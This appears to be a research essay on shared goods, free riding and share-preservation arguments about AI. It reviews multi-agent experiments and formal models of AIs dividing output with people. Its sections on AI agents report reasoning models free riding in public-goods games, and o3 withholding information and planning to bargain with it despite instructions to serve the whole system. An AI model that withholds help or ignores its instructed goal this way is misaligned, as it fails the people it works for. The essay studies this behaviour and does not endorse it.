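People can buy electricity with their share of resources. A kilowatt-hour that runs a data centre cannot also heat a house, and the power company can cut off anyone who doesn't pay.

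Suppose ten groups each have wealth of 100 and spend 3 of it on electricity, and the supply is fixed at 100 units. Each gets 10 units. Then one group opens data centres and spends 30. Total spending rises to 57, so each of the other nine gets only 5.3 units for its 3. Any one of them can get back to 10 units by spending 6, because a tenth of the money spent on electricity still buys a tenth of the electricity. But if all nine try to get back to 10 units, each ends up spending 30. No group has lost any of its share of wealth, but electricity has become ten times as expensive. In practice, the high price would lead somebody to build more power stations, though that takes years.

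Something like this has happened in the eastern United States, where PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion, or 63 percent, of the second year's bill to data centres.

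The reliability of a grid is harder to divide than its electricity. In December 2025, PJM's capacity auction fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target, even at the highest price the rules allowed. A shortage can black out customers who have paid their bills. A rich group can buy generators, but switching to them can disrupt the grid for everyone else. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, about 60 data centres switched to their own backup supplies almost at once. This left the grid with 1,500 megawatts too much power, and its operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far.

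Tap water is much like electricity. In 2021, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water consumed in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, and the company agreed to pay for new waterworks there. Groundwater can be different. Under Texas law, landowners may generally pump as much as they like from under their land, even if a neighbour's well runs dry, unless a local water district limits them. This makes the water close to fish in the open sea until it is piped, when it becomes a private good. Texas could change that by changing its law, as Cowen's argument implies.

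### Orbital space

Orbits around the Earth are also rival, because two satellites cannot safely be in the same place, but it is very hard to keep others from using them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming any part of space.

AI companies have begun to want a lot of this space because solar panels in a suitable orbit get sunlight almost all the time. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. About 14,000 working satellites were in orbit at the time. Companies often ask for far more satellites than they launch, so the million is better read as an upper limit.

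The danger of collisions grows faster than the number of satellites because each collision involves two satellites. If ten groups have equal fleets in similar orbits and each doubles its fleet, the number of possible collisions roughly quadruples, while each group still owns a tenth of the satellites. A group that removed its whole fleet from orbit would eliminate only 19 percent of the possible collisions. Seventy times as many satellites would mean about 5,000 times as many close approaches if nothing else changed. SpaceX would spread its satellites over a wide range of altitudes, which would lower that figure considerably.

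Satellites also steer out of each other's way. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made roughly 300,000 such manoeuvres in 2025. Sarah Thiele and colleagues estimated that year that if all satellites lost the ability to steer, for instance in a severe solar storm, a serious collision would happen within days, compared with months in 2018.

A single group can do great damage to a shared orbit. When China destroyed one of its own old satellites in a 2007 weapons test, it created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which are still in orbit. A group can armour its satellites or buy spares, but it has no way to buy a clean orbit of its own.

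### Permits, quotas and slots

Governments can divide some shared goods by limiting total use and giving each user a share of the limit. Alaska's halibut fishery is one example. By the early 1990s, so many boats were racing for the fish that the season lasted only a few days a year. In 1995 the government gave each boat owner a fixed percentage of the yearly catch, to use or sell. Owners no longer had to race, and the season grew to about eight months.

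Emission permits work in the same way. Suppose ten groups emit 4.3 billion tonnes of CO2 each, and they agree on a total limit of 20 billion tonnes. Each group receives permits for 2 billion tonnes, a tenth of the limit, and can sell them or buy more. A group can also buy permits and leave them unused. Each unused permit keeps a tonne of CO2 out of the air, because nobody else may emit it instead.

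A permit is worth something only while people obey the limit. If one group ignores it and goes on emitting 4.3 billion tonnes, the others' permits do not stop the extra 2.3 billion from warming them, and they have less reason to keep to the limit. The European Union has courts to enforce its limit. An EU company that emits without a permit pays a fine of more than €100 a tonne and still owes the permit. By 2024, emissions from the industries and power stations in the EU scheme had fallen to about half of their 2005 level, though cheaper renewable energy also helped. Countries face no comparable penalty. Canada was going to miss its target under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, and its government estimated that complying would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars. In 2011 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

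Satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stay over the same spot on the ground. They need to be spaced out so that their radio signals don't interfere, so governments coordinate positions through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Tonga, with about 100,000 people, applied for 16 positions in the late 1980s, ended up with about half a dozen and rented them out. The positions were valuable because the large countries respected the agency's register, and they had little to do with Tonga's share of the world's resources.

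Lower orbits, where most satellites now fly, have no such system of slots. In 2020, Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated that an internationally agreed yearly fee on each satellite, rising to about $235,000 by 2040, would more than quadruple the long-run value of the space industry by preventing congestion. If only one country charged the fee, operators could register elsewhere. Someone with a tenth of the world's resources can buy many permits, slots or quotas, but cannot set the limit that makes them valuable. Enforcing a limit is also a shared good, because the enforcer bears the cost while everyone benefits.

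### An experiment on self-reliance

A group that can protect itself may stop helping to protect others. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, tested this with 50 groups of four people. They compare the choice to coastal villagers deciding whether to build one dam around the village or separate dams around their own houses.

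In each of 50 rounds, players divided their points between a public pool, a private pool and an amount they held back. If the public pool reached 180 points, all four players kept what they had held back. Otherwise, players kept it only if they had put enough into the private pool. This private solution required 75, 65, 55 or 45 points or was unavailable, and this changed every ten rounds. In half of the groups, every player had 90 points a round. In the others, two players had 120 and two had 60.

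When there was no private solution, 78 percent of groups reached the public threshold, whether or not their members had equal means. Groups reached it less often as the private solution became cheaper. At a price of 45, none of the equal groups reached the threshold, and 93 percent of their members protected themselves. Among the unequal groups, 26 percent still reached it, and 55 percent of members protected themselves.

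Four private solutions at 45 points each cost 180 points, the same as the public one, and more people in the equal groups ended up safe than when they had relied on one another. At 65 points each, four private solutions would cost 260, which wastes 80 points.

The problem was much worse in unequal groups. A poor player had 60 points and could not buy private protection at a price of 65, and two poor players together had only 120 of the 180 points that the public solution required. If all four players had paid half of their points toward the public solution, the rich would have kept 60 each and the poor 30. A rich player who bought private protection kept 55. If both rich players did this, they would each end up with 5 points fewer than under the public solution, and the poor players would lose all their points.

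Many rich players contributed nothing. The poor put a larger share of their points into the public pool than anyone else, and they most often lost what they had left. As the price of the private substitute fell, the earnings gap between rich and poor widened. How the poor fared depended partly on the luck of which rich players they were grouped with, because rich players who had been more generous in a separate task also gave more to the public pool. Some rich players withdrew their support when the poor gave less, and the poor then gave more, which Gross and colleagues interpret as a form of pressure.

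The players could also vote to let an outsider decide for all four of them. In the unequal groups, 51 percent of the poor but only 37 percent of the rich voted for this, and it won a majority 30 percent of the time. The 61 outsiders Gross and colleagues recruited chose the public solution more often than the groups did, and their decisions would have narrowed the gap considerably.

The stakes were small, at about €11.60 per person, and a private dam in the game gave complete protection, which few real substitutes do. Warren (2020), in *When people are better able to rely on their own resources*, points out another difference, which is that taxes make people pay for public schools and hospitals even if they use private ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the result applies fully within a country. The experiment is probably closer to reality between countries, where nobody can levy such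 a tax.

### If AI makes protection cheap for the rich

AI could lower the price of many private substitutes, such as indoor farms, vaccines and privately written software. If the price falls far enough for everyone to afford them, as in the equal groups, people may be safer than they were when they had to cooperate. But problems arise while only the rich can afford protection.

In the earlier example, where the benefit of a shared good was 100 ln G, a group with 30 percent of the resources paid for a supply of 30, and seven groups with 10 percent each used it for free. Suppose the large group buys a substitute that cuts its stake in the shared good to a third. It will then pay no more than a small group would, and the supply will drop to 10. Each small group's net benefit will fall from 34 to about 22. The large group comes out ahead if the substitute is worth at least 50 more than it costs.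 The small groups lose this benefit even though they keep their entire share of resources and nobody attacks them.

AI could also make the shared solution cheaper, as mass production has done for solar panels. If the public dam in the experiment had cost 90 points instead of 180, a rich player's proportional share would have been 30 points, less than half the 65 that private protection cost. The rich would then have had a strong reason to stay with the shared solution, so a lot depends on whether AI first makes shared or private protection cheaper.

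The order matters because a private sea wall or power station lasts for decades. A group that has already paid for one has less to gain from the shared good, even if the others later find a cheap way to supply it. In the experiment, by contrast, players bought their protection again in every round, so a rich player who had left could rejoin the others in the next one.

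## AI agents that each serve one group

As people hand more of their business to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without asking for approval at each one, these agents may also take over decisions about shared goods. Suppose each of ten groups has an equally capable agent that is loyal to it. This meets the requirement of strategy-stealing that no group lose ground for lack of a good AI. But an agent that looks after only its own group will still ignore the harm that the group's emissions do to the other nine, so in theory loyal agents look after shared goods no better than selfish groups do.

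People often free ride less than theory predicts, and AI agents might too. Several research teams have tested this by having agents manage simulated commons.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a lake, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. Each run has five agents, all copies of the same model (*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, 2025). The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons it never recovers.

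Five agents can therefore each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock drops to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is too little for each to take 12 again.

A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison had no successful runs. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, at 53 percent, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 percent. Several weaker models used up the whole resource in the first month, so each agent got 20 units instead of the 120 it would have got from a year of restraint.

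When Piatti and colleagues stopped agents based on the four most successful models from talking to each other, the agents overused the resource by 22 percent more. In another test, a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 percent, though in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

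Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to poor forecasting. When they asked models to choose a catch outside the group, no model chose a sustainable one more than 30 percent of the time. The resource lasted four months longer on average when they added one sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount.

### Reasoning models that free ride

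Better reasoning should prevent mistakes like these, but it can also lead an agent to the textbook argument for free riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds without talking, and the instructions gave them no goal.

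Each agent got 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally, so in a group of seven, a contributed token returned 0.23 to its owner and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another, where each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

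The four ordinary models contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average and almost never gave 5 or fewer. Llama 3.3 averaged 18.7, about the same as people in the experiment that inspired this one. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave 5 or fewer 69 percent of the time. Its written explanations included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Every model used rewards more than punishments, unlike people in the original experiment, who mostly punished.

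Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation, and that developers may have to train models specifically to cooperate. The evidence that reasoning itself reduces cooperation is weaker. One reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned for longer (9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high), although the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

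The free riders also earned less. The o1-mini agents earned about 40 tokens a round, while the GPT-4o agents earned 48. However, each agent played only against copies of itself, so the experiment did not measure what a group would gain if its agent were the only free rider among cooperators.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the incentive to free ride. Ten copies of a model spent 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. Each finished task paid $10,000 to the agent that submitted it, but the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that requested whatever it lacked and sent whatever others requested completed about 204 tasks.

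Of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to that ceiling, at 79 percent. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15 percent. About 39 percent of o3's private notes contained plans to hold information back or bargain with it. GPT-4.1-mini had a different problem, since it reached only 14 percent even when a program answered every request.

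A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the ceiling. Step-by-step instructions for the best policy doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Yadav and colleagues infer that more intelligence will not solve coordination by itself, and that designers have to build cooperation in.

Their diagnosis of o3-mini is less convincing. They class it as uncooperative because it reached only 17 percent when it had to answer automatic requests. But it answered 95 percent of requests when the agents made their own, so it may have been unable to keep up with the much larger number of automatic ones.

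### Four users and an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing agents with separate clients. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 each managed one user's electricity for 24 rounds. Each agent's goal was to keep its own user supplied for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that draining the shared reserve would reduce its future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve it. The agents could not communicate.

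Each user had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 at night, so the four together were short by 11 kWh a round. They could draw on the reserve, which held up to 60 kWh, switch off up to 3 kWh of non-essential use each, or buy expensive power from the grid. The reserve refilled by

rS(1 − S/K)

each day, where S is the energy stored, K is the capacity and r sets the speed. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied r so that this peak was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh.

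When the peak refill covered the 11 kWh shortfall, all three models kept the reserve at least about half full. When the peak refill was 9.17 kWh, the models practically emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs. By the study's figures, the users could have prevented this by each using roughly half a kWh less a night.

Two calculated benchmarks show that the loss was avoidable. Both treat a kWh bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and a kWh switched off as a loss of 0.5. A planner who counts the losses of all four users preserves the reserve in all these conditions. Four users who each count only their own losses also do so in all these conditions if they are patient enough, as they are when each round counts 95 percent as much as the one before. At 90 percent, they drain the reserve about as badly as the agents did. A loss ten rounds ahead counts 60 percent as much as one today in the first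 case and 35 percent in the second.

Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the collapse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the agents behaved as if impatient, but that poor planning, an incomplete understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full mark from 46 to 10 percent but did not help the other two models.

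The selfish benchmark is approximate. It assumes that each user sticks to fixed proportions throughout, and the search for it stops once no user can find a change that improves that user's result by more than about 5 percent. Selfish users with a freer choice of strategies might do more damage than this benchmark shows.

### Contracts between agents

The most encouraging results come from agents with openly selfish instructions. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including a three-player public-goods game. Each player has one token, and each token contributed gives every player 0.5 points. Players earn 1.5 points each if all contribute and 1 each if none do, but a player who keeps their token while the other two contribute earns 2.

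Without help, the agents gained only 7 percent of what they would have gained by fully cooperating, and the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make it in an agent's interest to cooperate. They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned them the most.

| Arrangement | Gain captured at first | After users switch models |
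|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past play | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

A contract in the three-player game might require anyone who keeps their token to pay 0.3 to each of the others. A player who contributes loses 0.5 on the token but avoids paying 0.6, so contributing is the better choice whatever the others do. The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on which one to use.

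The experiment's software enforced the contracts, so no agent could sign one and then refuse to pay. Groups that share a climate have no comparable enforcer, as Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol showed. Repeated play doesn't need one, so the 59 percent result is more relevant to these groups, but everyone defecting is still a stable outcome under repeated play.

Agents in these games may fail to cooperate because they are incompetent or because they are loyal to their clients. Agents that empty a lake in the first month fail their own clients, and better models should make that mistake less often. In a single public-goods game, however, free riding is the correct choice for an agent whose only job is to earn points for its client, and a more capable agent will make that choice more reliably. GPT-4o cooperated most in the games without added arrangements but earned the least, so a group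 that wanted a loyal agent would replace it. When o3 withheld help, it showed neither incompetence nor loyalty, because its instructions were to serve everyone and it gained nothing by refusing.

### From games to real delegates

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or were small and cheap when they came out, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. The reasons for the failures are a better guide. Poor forecasting should become rarer, but the incentive to free ride is the same whichever model is playing.

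The agents also faced commons that were much simpler than real ones. GovSim's prompts explained how fast the fish would multiply, and every agent could see each catch. Climate negotiators, by contrast, don't know exactly which temperatures are dangerous, and the benefits of restraint take decades to arrive. Familiar puzzles may also make the models look more capable than they are. Tewolde and colleagues found that they did best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because their training data contained so many discussions of it.

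Real agents will take instructions from clients. If one added sentence could keep GovSim's resources going for four more months, instructions from a client who cares about the climate should matter a lot. Clients may also make the final decision themselves. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) let 1,500 people consult a chatbot about 30 kinds of decision, including contributions to a public good. The chatbot mostly argued for what people were already inclined to do, yet on average their choices moved away from those inclinations. An AI adviser may therefore make selfish clients less selfish and generous clients less generous.

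Nobody has yet run the most direct test of this question, in which strong agents would represent clients with different interests, negotiate for a long time, and have to enforce any agreement themselves.

### AIs that care a little about everyone

An AI could instead give some weight to the welfare of all people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks whether people would stay as well off as they were before AI once AI no longer needed them. In one part of the model, several AIs all care about people to some degree. Human welfare is then a public good among the AIs, because when one of them gives to people, it also advances the others' goals.

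In the model, the AIs divide a total output of 1 in each period. AI number i controls a share rᵢ, gives xᵢ of it to people and keeps the rest for a goal of its own. Its payoff is

(1 − αᵢ)κ(rᵢ − xᵢ) + αᵢu(X).

Here αᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight AI i puts on human welfare, and κ is how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources. X is the total that people receive from all the AIs, and u(X) is their welfare, which rises more slowly as X grows. Each AI's resources grow in proportion to what it keeps.

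An AI gives as long as one more unit for people is worth more to it than what it loses by giving that unit. This holds while αᵢu′(X) is greater than (1 − αᵢ)κ, where u′(X) is the extra welfare that people get from one more unit. An AI that cares less about people stops sooner. Mohseni proves that an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more about people has already given everything it has.

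Let x_h be the share that leaves people exactly as well off as before AI. An AI acting alone would leave them better off than that only if its α were above

κ/(κ + u′(x_h)).

If one AI with its own resources is at or below this threshold, the human share eventually falls to x_h or lower, no matter how much the other AIs care.

Suppose u(X) = 1 − e^(−3X), the form Mohseni uses in examples, with x_h equal to one third and κ equal to 10. The threshold is then 0.90. Two AIs start with half of the resources each, one with an α of 0.95 and the other with 0.85. The first would like people to have 58 percent of output, so it gives them its entire half. The second would like them to have only 18 percent, so it gives nothing, and only its resources grow. Once the second AI's resources have doubled, the first controls a third of output, and people's share is back to what it was before AI. Their share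 keeps falling until it reaches 18 percent, when the second AI starts to give. By then, human welfare is 35 percent lower than before AI.

If all the AIs have the same α, the human share does not fall, because each can give the same fraction of what it has and none grows relative to the others. But the share may be low from the start. Ten equal AIs with an α of 0.85 would keep the human share at 18 percent indefinitely, although by their own standards all ten would be better off if together they gave people 94 percent. An enforceable contract like those in CoopEval could raise the share to 94 percent, but the model doesn't include one.

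Keeping the AIs equally caring would also take work, because any variant that gives less grows faster. In a related result, Mohseni finds that selfish variants spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that caring ones give away. If caring AIs give people a third of their resources, catching half of the selfish ones and confiscating half of what they own is not enough, because the expected penalty is only a quarter of their resources.

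The threshold rises with capability, to 0.99 when κ is 100. This depends on the assumption that an AI can always use more resources for its own goal. An AI whose goal was easier to satisfy would not need to care nearly as much, and could leave people with plenty.

Giving each AI a single group to care about would remove part of the problem. Only one AI would then care about a given group's food and housing, so it could not rely on the others to provide them. A stable climate would still benefit all ten groups, but each AI would count only the benefit to its own group.

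## Replies in defence of share preservation

If one of ten groups with loyal agents is ruining something the other nine depend on, the nine could use their combined 90 percent of the world's resources to make that group stop.

### Stopping a minority

Christiano argues that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not the reverse. If a small group gains by working mainly with people who share its values, a large group can do the same and find more partners. Some manoeuvres are hard to copy, such as exploiting a parliament's obscure rules, but a majority may be able to set up a different parliament. In a summary of the argument, Rohin Shah added that people with 99 percent of resources could do better than copying an unaligned AI, because they could jointly shut it down.

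This works best when one group does visible damage that others can stop in time, such as a state cooling the planet too much.

To stop a hostile group, the majority has to know who it is. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that such a group would hide until it was ready to strike first, and might then win with only 0.25 percent of the world's resources. Others replied that strategy-stealing means the majority had an equally good option from the start, not that it waits to copy the enemy's move. But the majority can hardly strike first if it doesn't know it has an enemy. To stop an attack with an engineered organism, it would have to inspect laboratories before anyone had done anything wrong.

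Stopping the tenth group must also be worthwhile for the groups that do it. Suppose it takes 30 units of resources and is worth 5 units to each of the other nine. If all nine share the burden equally, each contributes about 3.3 and comes out ahead. If two drop out, the remaining seven still gain by contributing about 4.3 each, so every group would like to be one of the two. If four drop out, the other five would lose by acting, because each would have to contribute 6.

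The reply also doesn't help when the majority is doing the damage. If all ten groups run dirty power stations, they need to restrain themselves, which is a different problem from stopping an opposing minority.

This arrangement protects a group with a tenth of the resources only while the majority shares its aims. Suppose ten equal groups vote on whether to act, six votes are enough, and each of the other nine is as likely to vote yes as no. The tenth group's vote changes the outcome only when exactly five others vote yes, which happens about a quarter of the time. The same majority could also turn against the group, as Taylor's first theorem allows. A united coalition with 90 percent of the world's resources has a good deal of safety, but a group's 10 percent mostly gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the coalition.

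### A contest for distant galaxies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends a narrower claim. He thinks that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the contest is mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the very long run. Such people want resources, most of which are far from Earth, and a galaxy that one group uses is not available to another. He allows a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

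Greenblatt also accepts that keeping up with rivals might require unpleasant measures, such as living in a bunker sealed against disease and limiting contact with other people's ideas. This is a large concession if safety includes being able to go outside. People could also own all resources even if most of them had died. In a related debate about gradual disempowerment, a commenter who expected people to keep most power still found it plausible that over half of them would die in conflicts during the transition to advanced AI.

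Wei Dai objects that the contest is not unit-sum even for people who care only about the long run. He gives a game in which A and B compete and at most one can win.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button that ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which makes B the winner, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60 percent chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

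We can solve the game by starting with B's choice. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B would press. A can work this out. If A passes, B presses and wins 60 percent of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once.

B wins everything without touching the button. A loses because A would be fairly content with B's victory, while B would get nothing from A's. If A also got nothing from B's victory, A would have pressed the button and won 60 percent of the time. A surrenders whenever B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A.

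B would accept a coin toss, worth 1.5, if it believed that A would otherwise press. But B knows that A would rather surrender than press. Greenblatt answers such worries by saying that negotiation should be fairly easy, because few parties are likely to have values that make a deal impossible. Dai replies that negotiation is easy in this game too. The outcome is efficient and nobody takes a risk, yet the more careful side gives up its whole share to avoid a joint loss. With other payoffs A would not surrender, so the game proves only that such cases are possible.

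Christiano had described a starker version, in which 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 percent cannot copy the threat, because they have far more to lose. Suppose the world is worth 100. The majority keeps 50 if it gives in. If it refuses, it keeps 99 if the threat is a bluff and nothing if it is real. Giving in is therefore better if the majority thinks the threat is more than 49.5 percent likely to be real. A majority would face fewer threats if it were truly committed to never giving in and others knew this.

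Dai also doubts that colonising space is unit-sum, citing Robin Hanson's idea that rival colonisers might burn most of what they find in order to travel faster than one another. In Dai's simple model, two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each can burn part of what it owns to claim more, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to the amounts burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

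0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

Each player burns 0.25, the point at which burning a little more would lose them as much as it gained. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, though they would have had 1 each if neither had burned anything. Their shares are unchanged, but a quarter of the total resources is gone. If ten players each start with a tenth of the first galaxy, then by the same formula each burns nine tenths of its holding and finishes with 0.11 instead of 0.20.

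Whether a real race would be so wasteful is a question of physics. Greenblatt's impression is that a group could send out an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed using a tiny fraction of its resources, so burning more would gain it little. The energy requirements support his view, since going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and gets a probe to its destination only 0.9 percent sooner. Another participant in the discussion had once thought Hanson was probably right, but lowered his confidence to about 30 percent after looking into it. He pointed out that Hanson's papers give no estimate of the fraction of resources that would be lost, and that it could be less than a millionth. But colonisers might also waste resources by sending ever more ships to fight over each star, and nobody in the exchange had a good estimate of that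 loss.

Dai is right about the theory, since a game with threats and waste is not unit-sum. Greenblatt may still be right that the departures from unit-sum are small over billions of years. In that case, keeping a share is a reasonable goal for someone who cares almost entirely about distant galaxies, provided that people survive to reach them and nobody can credibly threaten to destroy everything. It is a poor goal for people who need a habitable Earth in the meantime.

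### Losses that nobody wants

Carlsmith's distinction between two kinds of competitive loss offers a better defence of share preservation on Earth. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. No party wants losses of this kind, so all of them have a reason to agree to avoid them, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will help them commit to such agreements.

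Other losses come from disadvantages built into good values. People who refuse to lie, who stop to reflect or who have fragile bodies to protect may lose to rivals without these burdens. Carlsmith's main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Nobody can bargain with it to stop the waste, because it wants nothing else. Carlsmith thinks people would have to prevent such agents from arising or growing powerful, and he is frightened by how much control this might require.

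The same behaviour can belong to either kind. In the debate about gradual disempowerment, one commenter imagined two teams of people and AIs. Only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The first team asks its AI for as much power as possible. The second asks for the same but insists that people stay in charge, so it loses. If the people on both teams want to stay in charge, an agreement could save them all. If those on the first team don't care about staying in charge, the second team has a disadvantage that no agreement will remove.

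Most damage to the climate, public debate and shared software is of the first kind, since hardly anyone wants, for example, a hotter planet for its own sake. A terrorist with a pathogen, or an AI that does not need living things, is closer to the second. Carlsmith's distinction therefore suggests that shared goods are mostly the easier problem, and that ten groups with good advisers would solve it by making deals. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* was less sure. He said his view depended on whether collective action gets easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together, since clever diplomats might race to commit themselves first instead of settling.

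Forethought began by hoping that voluntary contracts would work and ended up doubtful. Its example has $100 trillion and 10 billion people, and everything costs $1 a unit. Each person's welfare is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is what a person spends on basic needs, y is what they spend on personal projects, such as simulations of themselves, and g is the total that everybody spends on a moral public good. A person values a dollar spent on personal projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the moral public good.

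| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Personal projects | Moral public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought explains the figures in its notes. When a person spends $x on basic needs, another dollar adds 1/(2√x) to their welfare. At $400 this falls to 0.025, the same as a dollar of personal projects, so a person acting alone spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on personal projects. If everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives leads to $10 billion of spending on the moral public good. That is worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of personal projects. Each person therefore keeps $100 for basic needs and gives away the other $9,900.

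By this formula, people each get a welfare of 260 if they act separately and 505 if they act together. But anyone who leaves the agreement while the others keep to it gets both benefits, for a total of 755.

Ten groups would have trouble even reaching the bottom row. If one person controlled each group's money, an agreement among the ten would multiply each dollar by only ten, but the moral public good needs a multiple of 5 billion to be worth buying. How people divide power inside each group can therefore matter more than whether the group keeps its tenth of the resources.

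The obvious contract has people pay only if enough others do. A single refusal stops it if everyone must sign, but if only 90 percent must, each person can hope that the others will be enough. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar of shared spending at one cent. If 900 sign, each signer pays $1 and everybody gets $9 of benefit. It is not stable for all 1,000 to sign. If everyone is equally likely to sign, the stable probability is about 89.5 percent, and the contract goes ahead only about a third of the time.

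Large populations can do better or much worse. With 100 million people who value a shared dollar at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract succeeds only 0.001 percent of the time, though each person would still get $900 of benefit for $1.

A contract is more likely to go ahead when fewer groups are involved. Suppose ten groups each gain 20 cents from every shared dollar, and nine must sign. By the same method, each signs with a probability of 88 percent, and the contract goes ahead 65 percent of the time. The groups could do better by agreeing in advance which nine will sign. None of the nine would then gain by refusing, because its refusal would end the deal. This works only if the other eight would abandon the deal, and they may not want to. When a member left the climate coalition, the rest gained by continuing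 without it, which made leaving attractive.

Forethought considers several improved contracts. One pays signers a small sum if the deal fails, but people are tempted to free ride because the deal might succeed without them. Another matches donations, but someone has to supply the matching money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that no voluntary scheme of certain one-round kinds can guarantee that everybody contributes to a non-excludable good. Forethought spent less time on schemes with several rounds, which might work better. In the games where contracts between AI agents succeeded, software enforced the payments.

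Advanced technology could even create a new way to free ride. People who expected a contract offer might change their values so they no longer cared about the good. The organiser would then leave them out, and they could keep their money. An organiser could prevent this by promising to include everyone who had ever cared, but people might change their values before the promise was made.

Forethought also considers cooperation without a contract. If distant decision-makers reason in similar ways, a person can treat their own choice to give or free ride as evidence that many others will do the same. Anyone who accepts this reasoning is no longer tempted to free ride. AI agents don't seem to accept it by default, since copies of o1-mini contributed little when they played only against each other.

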